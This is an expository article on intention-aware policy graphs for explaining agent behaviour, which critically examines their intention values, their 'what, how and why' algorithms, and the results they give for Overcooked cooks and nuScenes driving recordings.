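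The choice of desires can guarantee that an intention is attributed. Montese and colleagues use a threshold of C = 0.5 and define one desire for obeying a stop sign and another for ignoring it. Both apply when a moving car is near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light. Braking or stopping fulfils the first desire, and every other action fulfils the second. In each such state, the chances of immediately fulfilling the two desires therefore add up to 1. Since the intention value for a desire cannot be lower than the chance of fulfilling it immediately, at least one of the two values must reach 0.5, whatever the car does. Both values can reach 0.5, because a car may coast in one frame of the recording and brake in the next.

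### Why the exact value is often 1

The intention value I_d(s) is a *hitting probability*, a standard quantity in probability theory. We can add a node called "fulfilled" to the graph, which the agent never leaves, and redirect to it every arrow on which the agent performs a_d in S_d. The resulting graph is a Markov chain, and I_d(s) is the probability that a chain starting at s ever reaches "fulfilled".

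The probability of fulfilling a desire from each state is also a value function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state under a given policy. If fulfilling the desire earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and nothing else earns anything, the expected total reward equals the probability of fulfilment. This value function does not use *discounting*, the usual practice of reducing a reward for each step of delay, so a delivery after 300 steps counts as much as one after three.

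This definition has a consequence that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not draw. If a finite graph has a route from every state to every other, and the agent sometimes performs a_d in at least one state of S_d, then the exact intention value is 1 in every state. This is because, for some number n, the agent has a positive chance of fulfilling the desire within n steps from every state. If q > 0 is the smallest of those chances, the probability that the agent has not fulfilled the desire after kn steps is at most (1 − q)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

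If the parcel robot returned to A after charging, with the parcel still on board, its value would be 1 at A, B and D, even if it dropped the parcel on only one in a thousand visits to the door. In such a graph, no threshold could separate a robot that delivers promptly from one that rarely does.

Values below 1 must then have another source, such as the end of a run. In the original example, charging ends the run, and this alone keeps the value at A down to 0.639. But many runs end only because the recording does. An *Overcooked* episode stops after 400 steps, and Montese and colleagues note that some of their driving scenes break off in the middle of a manoeuvre. The last state of a recording has no next state, so it adds nothing to the counts. If the same state also occurs in the middle of other runs, the graph continues from it as though the recording had not ended. If it occurs only at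 the end, it becomes a dead end and lowers the values of the states that lead to it.

The other source is ε, which can have a much larger effect than in the parcel example. The algorithm compares ε with the probability of each path, not with the combined probability of all the paths it discards. For example, a robot might be certain to deliver but drift at random to the left or right side of a corridor at each step, in a graph with separate nodes for the two sides. With 13 such steps to go, each of the 8,192 paths has a probability of 0.00012, and the algorithm adds them up to 1. With 14 to go, each of the 16,384 paths has a probability of 0.00006, so the algorithm discards them all and returns 0. Solving the equations exactly would avoid this.

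The published values suggest that the cut-off matters in practice. In the Simple kitchen, the cook trained with a human-like partner does most of the serving, and the pair delivers about 12 or 13 soups per episode. Even if every episode ended in a dead end, deliveries would far outnumber dead ends, so the exact value for serving should be close to 1 in any common state. Yet Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report a value of only 0.505 for a common state in which this cook stands at a finished pot holding a dish. They explain that the cook often abandons the delivery and lets its partner serve, but the definition also counts soups the cook delivers later in the episode.

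The total entropy of this cook's graph is 2.21 bits per step, so by a rough calculation the probability of a typical path falls below the 0.0001 cut-off after about six steps. The algorithm follows paths somewhat further than this because it combines different actions that lead to the same node. From that state, the cook can serve in four actions, but the pair delivers a soup only about every 32 steps. The cut-off therefore keeps the current delivery and probably excludes most later ones.

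Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as "the desires we expect the agent to accomplish (soon)". The formula has no term for "soon", so ε limits the time frame only as a side effect. This limit also varies with the choice of predicates. More detailed predicates usually split one likely path into several unlikely ones, which can lower the intention values even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Differences in intention values between two graphs of the same agent therefore partly reflect how far back the algorithm searched in each.

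An explicit deadline would be easier to interpret. The probability that the parcel robot at A delivers within three actions is 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.547, whether or not it can return after charging. Discounting would also work. If the robot can return to A after charging, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, the values are 0.72 at A, 0.82 at B and 0.98 at D instead of 1 everywhere. Either change would require the explainee to decide what counts as soon.

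### Choice with commitment

For the meaning of "intention", Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues refer to Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who analysed commitment through the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the formal definitions. The central one is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

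- it has chosen that p will be true later;
- it believes that p is not true yet; and
- it will not give up this choice until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

For Cohen and Levesque, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done that action immediately after believing it was about to do so. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent whose goals persist in this way "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque also allow for intentions that depend on other beliefs and goals. For example, a courier could stop intending to deliver a parcel on learning that the customer had cancelled the order.

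Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that the graph captures the two things an intention requires. The transition probabilities show that the world allows the agent to fulfil the desire, and the policy shows that the agent works towards it. The intention value partly reflects both. It is above zero only if the graph contains a route to the goal that ends with the agent's own action. It also includes second attempts, which contribute 0.115 of the parcel robot's value at B. According to the survey page *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), a reasonable theory of intention should include an inclination to try again after failure.

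The same page lists requirements that the number does not meet. Agents should believe that their intentions are possible, but the graph contains no beliefs. Agents should also not adopt intentions that conflict. A threshold above 0.5 prevents an explainee from attributing two goals that exclude each other for the whole run, but this is because the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, and it involves no deliberation by the agent. The page also states that agents need not intend the side effects they expect, whereas the calculation treats every proposed outcome alike.

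Because intention-aware policy graphs do not model beliefs, they can assign a low value to an intention that someone has but is unlikely to fulfil. Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe Eva, a dialogue system built on Cohen and Levesque's theory that infers what its users want and helps them get it. When a user asks about nearby vaccination centres, Eva estimates the probability that the user intends to be vaccinated, and asks the user if the estimate is below 0.6. It then checks separately with the centre whether any vaccine is available. Someone on the way to a centre that has run out still intends to be vaccinated but has almost no chance of it. An intention-aware policy graph would give this person a value near zero, because C measures the chance of fulfilment rather than the probability of having the intention, which Eva estimates.

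Leaving out beliefs also avoids some logical difficulties. Creel and colleagues discuss Munindar Singh's objection that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition, nobody can intentionally perform the same action twice in a row. To have a persistent goal, an agent must believe it has not yet achieved the goal, but an agent that has just performed the action knows that it has. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome, so that a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke. Policy graphs avoid the problem because intention is calculated afresh from the current state. A cook that has just put in a second onion can have a high intention value for putting in a third.

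The most important omission is commitment, which two parcel robots can illustrate. One has no plan and chooses at random in each place, with the probabilities in the table. The other picks a plan before each run and keeps to it. In 63.9% of runs its plan is to deliver the parcel, however often it falls back to A. In 23.4% it is to charge at A, in 9.3% to charge on reaching B, and in 3.4% to charge on reaching D. Over many runs, the two robots produce the same policy graph, so both have an intention value of 0.639 at A. But for the planning robot, 0.639 is an average over runs in which it is certain to deliver and runs in which it is certain not to.

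By Cohen and Levesque's standard, the planning robot is committed on every run and the random one never is. An investigator couldn't distinguish them using the graph alone, but could if the recordings had been kept, by checking what each robot does when it returns to A. The planning robot always sets off again, while the random one goes to charge one time in five.

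## How the graph answers what, how and why

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the intention values to answer what an agent in a given state intends to do, how it will do it, and why it takes a particular action. Montese and colleagues query their graph of recorded driving with the same questions. Because all the answers consist of desires, actions and predicates, the person asking can follow one question with another. For example, someone who learns that a cook picked up soup to serve it can ask how the cook will get the soup to the serving area.

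### What it intends and how it will do it

The answer to "What do you intend to do in state s?" is a list of every desire whose intention value in s is at least C, along with that value. With C = 0.7, the parcel robot's list contains delivery (0.80) at B and is empty at A. A list can contain several desires, but it does not show which one the agent would give up first.

There are two algorithms for "How do you plan to fulfil this intention?" The first produces a single plan:

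1. If the current state is in S_d, add the action a_d to the plan and stop.
2. Otherwise, look at every recorded pair of an action and a resulting state, and pick the pair whose resulting state has the highest intention value.
3. Add that action to the plan, note which predicates change, and repeat from the new state.

For the parcel robot at A, the plan is to drive forward to B (0.80), drive forward to the door (0.95) and drop the parcel. The values along a plan never fall. Outside S_d, a state's value is a weighted average of the values of its possible next states, so at least one of those states has a value at least as high.

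Step 2 picks the result along with the action, so the plan depends on luck as well as the agent's choices. Driving forward from B leads to the door only 80% of the time, but the plan leaves out the other 20%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this kind of answer optimistic. It can be extremely optimistic, because step 2 can pick any recorded result, however rare. If the robot had once skidded from A straight to the door, its plan at A would be to drive forward and drop the parcel, which would work only if it skidded again. The plan also ends with a_d even if the agent rarely performs that action when it can.

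Where the exact intention values are all 1, every successor ties and this algorithm's plan could loop. Only the cut-off ε then gives the plan a direction, because it lowers the values of distant states.

The second algorithm samples possible futures. It repeatedly draws an action and its result using the graph's probabilities. A path ends in success if it reaches S_d, or in failure if it reaches a state with a value below C. A set of these paths shows the explainee what can go wrong.

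The share of successful paths can differ from the probability of fulfilment. With C = 0.7, 72% of the paths from B succeed, but the robot delivers the parcel from B 80% of the time. The share is too low because the algorithm counts a return to A as a failure, even though the robot often still delivers the parcel afterwards. With C = 0.6, a return to A no longer counts as a failure, and the share rises to 84%. This is too high because reaching the door counts as a success even if the robot then leaves without dropping the parcel.

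### Why it takes an action

The "why" algorithm first checks whether the agent has any attributed intention in the state. If it has none, the algorithm gives no answer, and the action counts as unintentional with respect to the proposed desires. Otherwise the algorithm calculates the *gain* for each attributed desire, which is the expected intention value after the action minus the present value:

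gain(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the possible next states s′.

If the gain is positive, the answer is that the agent took the action because it furthers the desire.

An action with a zero or negative gain may still be a gamble. In their 2024 preprint, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of people who play a lottery to gain money, although they will probably lose. For a possible gamble, the algorithm reports the probability that the intention value will be at least as high after the action as before, and the average value in those cases. The explainee judges whether these numbers justify the action. If they justify it for none of the agent's desires, the action again counts as unintentional. According to the preprint, this often happens with reinforcement-learning agents, which may still try out actions as they did during training.

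The formula gives the wrong result at the moment of fulfilment. When the parcel robot delivers its parcel, the run ends and the next state has a value of 0, so the gain is −0.95. The formula therefore rates delivering the parcel as the worst possible action for achieving that goal. Counting fulfilment as a value of 1 corrects the gain to +0.05.

### The example of state 11

The 2025 paper applies all three questions to one state, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues picked at random from the fairly common ones. This is state 11 in the Simple kitchen, from the graph of the cook trained with a human-like partner. The cook is holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup, with its partner to the south-west. The threshold is C = 0.5.

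- *What does it intend to do?* Serve soup, with an intention value of 0.505.
- *Why would it interact with the pot?* Because this raises the value for serving by 0.08.
- *How will it serve?* By the plan in the table.

| Action | Value afterwards | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interact | 0.82 | The cook holds soup instead of a dish, and the pot is empty |
| Right | 0.89 | The serving area is below the cook, and the pot is to its left |
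| Down | 1.00 | The cook faces the serving area, and the pot contains one or two onions |
| Interact | – | The cook delivers the soup |

These answers are easy to follow but depend heavily on the threshold C. If C were 0.51, the cook would have no attributed intention in state 11, and picking up the soup would count as unintentional.

The plan also seems to assume a better-than-average result from the first action. The expected value after that action is 0.505 + 0.08 = 0.585, but the plan gives 0.82. By the third step there is an onion in the pot. This cook cannot have added it while carrying soup, so the plan includes its partner adding it.

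However, the plan may not belong to state 11. The 2024 preprint gives the same plan, with the same three values, for state 84 in a different graph of the same cook, one without predicates for the partner. In state 84, the value for serving is already 0.82, and interacting has a 0.99 probability of raising it by about 0.01, which matches the plan without requiring a lucky outcome. Two graphs with different predicates would be unlikely to produce the same three values, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues may have carried the table over from the preprint. If so, the jump from 0.585 to 0.82 is a mistake in the example, but the algorithm still relies on luck.

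### What a gain measures

A consequence of these definitions, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not derive, limits what the "why" test can show. Outside S_d, the intention value of a state is the average of the expected values after each action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action. The gains are the differences from this average, so they must cancel out:

Σ P(a | s) × gain(a, s) = 0, summed over the agent's actions in s.

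An action therefore has a positive gain only if it is better for the desire than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The parcel robot at B has an intention value of 0.799 and two possible actions:

- Driving forward leads to an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.639 = 0.888, a gain of 0.089.
- Charging ends the run with a value of 0, a loss of 0.799.

The robot drives forward 90% of the time, and 0.9 × 0.089 equals 0.1 × 0.799, so the average is zero.

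If the robot stops charging at B and always drives forward, its intention value there rises to 0.905. The expected value after driving forward is also 0.905, so the gain is zero. By this test, driving forward no longer furthers the delivery, even though the robot has become more reliable. Only the gamble test still applies, giving an 80% chance of reaching the door, where the value is 0.95.

The same thing happens in any state outside S_d where an agent always takes the same action. If the result is also certain, the intention value doesn't change, and the action passes the gamble test only because the test accepts ties. If ties failed, the graph couldn't explain any step that a perfectly consistent agent takes toward its goal in a predictable world. But accepting ties also lets through an agent that stands still, since its intention value is certain to stay the same.

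In reinforcement learning, the gain is known as the *advantage* of an action. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proves a formula for the advantage that makes the effect of habit explicit:

advantage = (1 − P(a | s)) × (expected value after a − average expected value after the other actions).

For driving forward at B, this is 0.1 × (0.888 − 0) = 0.089. The first factor shrinks as the agent takes the action more often. Suau considers this useful in training because it stops frequent actions from dominating what the agent learns. In an explanation, this is a drawback because a small gain may mean either that the action hardly helps or that the agent nearly always takes it.

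The cancellation also limits how often the cook can choose Interact in state 11, where the recordings contain only Interact, Up and Down. If Interact gains 0.08, the other two actions must lose enough to balance it. They can lose at most 0.505 on average, so the cook can choose Interact at most 86% of the time. This bound is approximate because the cut-off ε discards unlikely paths, which can push a state's value below the average of its successors' values. Even an action the agent always takes can then show a small gain, which could explain the increase of 0.01 in state 84.

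### Why not another action?

Someone may ask a comparative question, such as why the robot drove forward instead of charging. If the recordings contain both actions, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking the "why" question about each and comparing the answers. At B, the answers are a gain of 0.089 for driving forward and a loss of 0.799 for charging. In state 11, "Why not go right?" has no answer in the graph because the cook never went right.

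The graph can be misleading even about an alternative that the agent did take. Suppose the parcel robot could also reach the door by a ramp, but used it only when a crowd blocked the corridor. The crowd often blocked the ramp too. If the predicates leave out the crowd, the graph might show that the ramp works 30% of the time and driving forward 80%. An explainee would conclude that the ramp is a poor choice, although it is the only one that works when the corridor is blocked.

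The recordings provide P(s′ | s, a), the probability of a result when the agent chose the action for its own reasons. The explainee is asking about P(s′ | s, do(a)), the probability of that result if the agent were forced to take the action regardless of those reasons. The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The two probabilities can differ when something missing from the predicates affects both the choice and the result.

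Suau describes a case in which the agent's own policy causes the problem. A key lies at one end of a corridor and a door at the other. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so a well-trained agent always has the key by the time it reaches the door. A graph that recorded only the agent's position would show that moving right at the end of the corridor always opens the door. But an agent that started beside the door without the key would fail to open it. Adding more recordings from the usual starting point would never reveal this.

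One limitation of the gain is that it combines what the agent chooses with what its surroundings allow, as Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. Montese proposes separating the two using a *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it could choose all its actions until it fulfilled the desire. For the parcel robot at B this is 1, because a robot that always drove forward and always dropped the parcel at the door would eventually deliver it. The shortfall from 1 to 0.80 is therefore due to the robot's own choices.

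Potential intention would also avoid the problem with habits. Driving forward keeps the potential at 1 and charging reduces it to 0, however often the robot does either. But a maximum calculated from the graph can include only recorded actions, so it would not help with the cook that never went right.

### The ladder of intentions

Someone who knows that a cook picked up soup in order to serve it may still ask why it wanted to serve soup. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, arranged such questions in a ladder, where each level contains the causes of the behaviour at the level below. *Ladder of intentions* (2025) developed this into a framework for comparing different kinds of agent, including reinforcement-learning agents and agents built on large language models. In Montese's summary, the ladder runs from the executed action at the bottom to the designer's intentions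 at the top, and the first three levels raise these questions:

- *Action:* Why did the agent choose this action, and why did it believe the action would carry out its policy or plan?
- *Policy:* Why did it follow this policy, and why did it believe the policy would fulfil its desires?
- *Priorities:* Why did it form this intention, and why did it believe the intention satisfied its priorities?

Intention-aware policy graphs address the second level, but they use substitutes for the agent's desires and beliefs. The explainee proposes the desire, and the agent's "belief" that it can fulfil that desire is a set of frequencies from the recordings.

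The third level is still in progress. Montese describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another car cuts in. A policy graph could show that the car had a high intention value for avoiding collisions and that stopping raised it, but not why avoiding a collision took priority over changing lanes. Montese aims to infer such priorities from behaviour, and notes that existing methods for explaining purposes assume that an agent pursues a single goal or only the most probable ones. Montese also leaves for future work the question of where the desires came from, which Malle classes as causal history.

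### Agents with a readable goal tree

These questions are much easier to answer if the agent's goals are written down. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents whose programmers specify their beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent has a *goal-plan tree*, in which goals branch into smaller goals and finally into actions. The agent must complete every branch of some goals, while the branches of others are alternatives, each with conditions for when it is available.

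In Winikoff's main example, an agent can get coffee from the staff kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office.
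- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff's algorithm finds the point in the tree where the two options diverge and drops everything that applies equally to both. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once full explanations exceeded ten parts.

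Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, analysing responses from 104 participants about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones. But when participants compared the two directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the other two. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation.

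Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, about why an agent did one thing instead of another, from counterfactual questions, about something hypothetical. A program can use a goal-plan tree to answer contrastive questions even if the agent has never taken the alternative. For example, the tree lists the shop as an option and the agent's preferences rank it below the kitchen, so the program can explain why the agent did not go to the shop. If the agent had never gone to the shop, a policy graph built from its behaviour would contain neither the trip nor the preference.

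## Measured results in a cooking game and on recorded driving

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues introduced two measures to assess how much of an agent's behaviour the method can explain and how often its explanations hold. They calculated both for the *Overcooked* cooks, and Montese and colleagues later used them on recorded driving. The measures are needed because an explanation of one action, such as that a cook picked up soup in order to serve it, does not show how well the method works in either respect.

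### Two measures that depend on the threshold

Both measures concern the states in which the explainee credits the agent with an intention, meaning those where I_d(s) is at least C. If S(I_d) is the set of these states, then:

- The *attributed intention probability* is the share of time that the agent spends in S(I_d). It equals Σ P(s), summed over S(I_d).
- The *expected intention* is the average intention value in S(I_d), weighted by time. It equals Σ I_d(s) P(s) / Σ P(s), with both sums over S(I_d).

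Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability by the attributed intention probability, which shows how much of the behaviour has an explanation. They measure reliability by expected intention, which estimates how often the agent will fulfil an intention once the explainee has attributed it. They left studies with people for future work, so a high interpretability score does not mean that anyone found the explanations easy to understand.

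In the parcel robot example, changing C raises one measure and lowers the other. Over many runs, the robot spends 42% of its steps at A, where its intention value for delivery is 0.64, 34% at B, where it is 0.80, and 24% at D, where it is 0.95.

| C | States with an attributed intention | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, B and D | 100% | 77% |
| 0.7 | B and D | 58% | 86% |
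| 0.9 | D | 24% | 95% |

The robot behaves identically in all three rows. Raising C removes the states with the lowest values first, so the expected intention can only rise and the attributed intention probability can only fall. If C is above 0.95, no state qualifies and the expected intention is undefined.

To summarise several desires at once, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take the highest intention value in each state and calculate both measures from those values. Adding a desire can therefore only increase the share of time with an attributed intention. It can also affect reliability, although they write that it would not. For example, a new desire with a value of 0.55 in states that previously had no attributed intention would lower the average.

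Trivial desires are a bigger problem. A robot vacuum cleaner would score almost 100% on both measures for the desire to drive forward somewhere, but we would learn nothing from those scores.

### How much a high expected intention proves

Expected intention is an average of values that are all at least C, so with C = 0.5 the lowest possible score is 50%. Values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would give 75%. A score of 91% is still high, but less impressive than it would be on a scale that started at zero.

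The threshold also excludes most failures from the average, because any state from which the agent usually fails to fulfil a desire has a value below C. An expected intention of 84% therefore does not mean that the agent fails in 16% of the situations where it could have pursued the goal.

A more basic weakness is that the calculation uses only the graph and does not check whether the agent went on to fulfil the desire in any run. Its result can therefore differ greatly from what the agent did. Suppose a vacuum cleaner enters a hallway containing a charger in 100 recorded runs. In 50 runs it docks immediately, and in the other 50 it stands still for nine steps, until the recording ends.

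If the hallway is a single node, the graph contains 50 dockings and 400 steps of standing still, leaving out the last step of each unfinished run because it has no next state. The graph therefore gives the robot a one-in-nine chance of docking at each step and an eight-in-nine chance of staying in the hallway. The graph does not represent the end of a recording, so the robot can keep trying indefinitely, and its intention value is 1 (or 0.999 with the usual cut-off ε). The expected intention is 99.9%, but the robot docked in only half of the runs.

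A direct test would take recordings not used to build the graph and check, at each step where the explainee would attribute an intention, whether the agent fulfilled the desire before the run ended. It could then compare the share of successes with the expected intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not report such a count. Their closest result is a set of plots that show the intention values through individual episodes and mark when the cook fulfilled a desire.

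### What the cooks appear to intend

For each cook, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They tested the desires to start cooking, to cook and to serve, with C = 0.5.

The method did best on the right-hand cook in Random 0, the kitchen divided by a counter. This cook has the pots and the serving area, and it learned from scratch together with its partner. The method attributed an intention to it 77% of the time, with an expected intention of 91%.

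The left-hand cook scored zero because the observers tested the wrong goals for it. It cannot reach the pots or the serving area, so it can never fulfil any of the three desires, although the pair's high game score depends on the onions and dishes it passes across. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires to put an onion or a dish on the counter.

The cook that trained with a human-like partner is also on the right-hand side of Random 0, but it spends 80% of its time waiting for onions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that the cook cannot behave intentionally while it lacks the means to fulfil a desire, but many observers would say that a cook waiting at the counter for an onion intends to make soup.

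In Simple, the cramped kitchen with one pot, one cook in each pair fills the pot and the other serves. The pair that learned from scratch keeps strictly to these roles, while the human-like cook in the other pair occasionally serves as well. Expected intention is very high for all four cooks, but the two that specialise in serving have an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that these two appear to be idle for most of the episode.

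Idleness is probably only part of the reason. The pair with the human-like cook delivers a soup about every 32 steps, and 15% of 32 is about five steps, roughly the time it takes to scoop up a soup and carry it to the serving area. During the other 27 steps, the serving cook is usually on course to serve another soup, but the cut-off ε probably excludes that delivery from the calculation. If so, the 15% mostly measures how close the cook is to its next delivery rather than how purposeful it is.

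### A random cook with reliable intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested the cook that acts at random. In Simple, its expected intention is high, but it spends less than 0.1% of its time (fewer than 600 of 600,000 steps) in states with an attributed intention. The high expected intention on its own would suggest to an explainee that the explanations are reliable. The researchers explain that random actions eventually fulfil a desire from a few states.

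Small counts probably contribute too. Suppose the random cook stands at the serving area with soup, in a state that occurs only once in the recordings. It has a one in six chance of interacting. If it does, the graph contains no other action for that state, so the intention value is 1. If it does something else, the value may well fall below C and be excluded from the average. Keeping the lucky interactions while excluding other outcomes can be enough to give a purposeless agent a high expected intention.

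An explainee needs both measures to recognise the random cook. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot one against the other for every value of C and use the area under the curve, which is very small for the random cook, as an overall measure of explainability. They also use these curves to compare sets of predicates, though most of the differences are slight. For the cook with the human-like partner in Simple, they prefer the simpler sets. In Random 1, the kitchen with narrow corridors, including what the partner is holding seems to help, especially when C is high.

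### An idle partner in a successful team

In Unident_s, the human-like cook's trained partner contributed nothing to the team's score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found this using the simpler desire measures, before calculating any intention values. The partner was never in a state where it could have fulfilled any of the desires, such as standing at a pot with an onion or at the serving area with soup.

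This is the clearest success among the *Overcooked* results, because the team's score would not have revealed the problem. But interpreting the numbers requires some knowledge of the kitchen. The left-hand cook in Random 0 also scores zero on every desire, yet it does useful work. In Unident_s the partner had its own onions, dishes, pots and serving area, so its zeros mean that it never used them to make soup. It may still have pursued some other goal, since the test covered only these three kinds of desire.

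### Where the two kinds of check disagree

The surrogate check, in which a policy graph controls a cook, gave a different result for Random 0. For the cook with the human-like partner, the pair scored nothing when the graph omitted the partner's position. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expected the intention measures to reflect this difference, but the measures hardly varied between the four sets of predicates.

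If a graph described the kitchen correctly, its surrogate would cook and serve about as often as the intention values imply. If the surrogate serves nothing, the graph's predictions are wrong when the surrogate follows the graph's policy. The values could still be roughly right for the original cook, which can see where its partner is and does serve soup. An investigator cannot use the intention measures to check this, because their calculation assumes that the graph's states contain everything relevant.

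The surrogate check and the desire measures have different weaknesses. In Unident_s, replacing the idle partner with a surrogate made little difference to the score, so the result did not show that the original cook had been useless. A surrogate can match an agent's score even when no one has identified the agent's goal. The desire measures immediately showed that the cook was idle, but they would not reveal that a graph lacked an important predicate.

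An investigator who can run the agent could use both checks, but neither tests the intention values themselves. Testing those values would require comparing predicted and actual fulfilments in new runs of the original agent.

### Revising the proposed goals

Low scores may be the fault of the agent, the predicates or the list of desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out which:

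1. Take a run of the agent, or simulate one from the graph, and plot every intention value over time.
2. Mark the long stretches in which no value reaches C. The agent may have no goal it can pursue at that point, or the explainee may not have proposed the right one.
3. Mark the stretches in which a value reaches C but the agent does not fulfil the desire, either because the value drops again or because it stays high for a long time without result. The agent may have given priority to another goal or behaved irrationally, or the predicates may have merged different situations.
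4. Examine what happened there, then add desires, rank them, change the predicates or correct the agent.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues demonstrated this on one Random 0 run of the cook with the human-like partner. Between steps 40 and 70, the cook had high values for adding an onion to each of the two pots, and eventually chose one. It showed no consistent preference between them. They conclude that the choice is random, and note that the cook could save time by filling one pot while the other cooks.

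Between steps 200 and 280, no intention reached the threshold. Both pots contained finished soup, so the only useful task was to serve it, but the cook had no dish. All the dishes were on its partner's side, and the partner kept putting more onions on the counter instead of passing one over. The plot showed which steps to examine, but the researchers found the cause by looking at the states of the kitchen.

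An explainee could now propose a desire to wait for a dish, where S_d contains the states in which both pots are finished and the cook's hands are empty, and a_d is staying put. This would probably fill the gap in the plot if the cook mostly stood still, but it might only label that behaviour without explaining it. A better test would be whether the cook promptly picks up a dish when one arrives and uses it to collect soup.

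At the end of the run, the cook held soup but kept trying to interact with an onion on the counter, which the graph could not explain. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues hypothesise that the cook had learned to keep the counter clear, because its partner cannot pass a dish over a counter full of onions. They did not test this. The right-hand cook gets all its onions from the counter, so it could pick one up either to clear space or to make soup. The recordings could separate these goals if they include moments when neither pot can take another onion, because a cook that only wanted to make soup would then have less reason to pick one up.

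The procedure may also attribute goals to accidental behaviour. Someone who sees the agent behave oddly can usually think of a desire that fits, and adding that desire will improve the interpretability score. A fairer test would be to propose desires using some of the 1,500 episodes and calculate the measures on the others.

### From cooking to driving

Montese and colleagues studied 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of short drives in Boston and Singapore. Each scene contains 40 frames. The eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering, lane position, progress along the lane and next turn. They also cover any stop areas, crosswalks, traffic lights, pedestrians, two-wheeled vehicles or other objects in front of the car. NuScenes does not label the car's actions, so the researchers derived labels such as "brake" and "turn left" from its speed, acceleration and steering angle.

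The predicates allow 122,880 combinations of values, but the 830 scenes contain only about 33,200 frames. As in the kitchen, many combinations are impossible or very rare, though an uncommon traffic situation may still appear in only a few frames.

Nine of the desires are safe, such as keeping in lane, turning, and braking or stopping for pedestrians. Four are unsafe: ignoring two-wheeled vehicles, ignoring stop signs, ignoring pedestrians at low speed, and ignoring pedestrians at higher speeds. The threshold is again C = 0.5.

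### Who was driving

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a history of the driving dataset, states that expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously". Montese and colleagues describe their subject as an autonomous vehicle. The original dataset paper, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), encourages this reading by saying that the data were collected using an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads. Caesar co-wrote both nuScenes papers.

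The goals in this study are therefore those of human drivers. The results show that the method can produce explanations from driving data, but they provide no evidence about the goals or flaws of a learned driving policy. Montese and colleagues intend the method partly for finding such flaws.

The graph combines recordings from Boston and Singapore, where people drive on opposite sides of the road, so it does not describe any single driver either. A change to the left lane usually moves a car away from the kerb in Boston and towards it in Singapore. None of the predicates identifies the city, so both manoeuvres can fall under the same desire and even the same node.

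Caesar and colleagues selected 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand from about 15 hours of driving recordings, favouring dense traffic, unusual objects, dangerous situations and manoeuvres such as lane changes. An attributed intention probability of 1% therefore means 1% of the time in these scenes, and the figure could be quite different on a normal journey.

### Safe and unsafe intentions

The main results were as follows.

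| Desire | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Brake or stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that much of the car's behaviour is interpretable and that the explanations are reliable. However, lane keeping is the only desire with a high attributed intention probability, and its definition is broad. The desire applies when the car is moving forward, aligned with its lane and not about to turn, and going straight, accelerating or braking all fulfil it. A driver in this situation has few other options, so a high score is almost guaranteed.

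The desire to turn left is also easy to fulfil. It applies when the car is at the end of a road, already steering left and about to turn left at the intersection, and turning left fulfils it. A high expected intention therefore mainly shows that a car that has started a manoeuvre tends to continue it.

When the car has an unsafe intention, it nearly always has a safe one too. If the two never coincided, the combined figure would be 75.4% + 6.2% = 81.6%. It is 75.7%, so the car has both about 5.9% of the time, which is roughly 95% of the time it has an unsafe intention. For example, a car that drives straight on at medium speed with a pedestrian in front fulfils both the desire to keep in lane and the desire to ignore pedestrians. The pedestrian may be in another lane, as Montese and colleagues acknowledge. An unsafe intention is therefore a reason to watch the scene, but it does not establish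 that the driver did anything dangerous.

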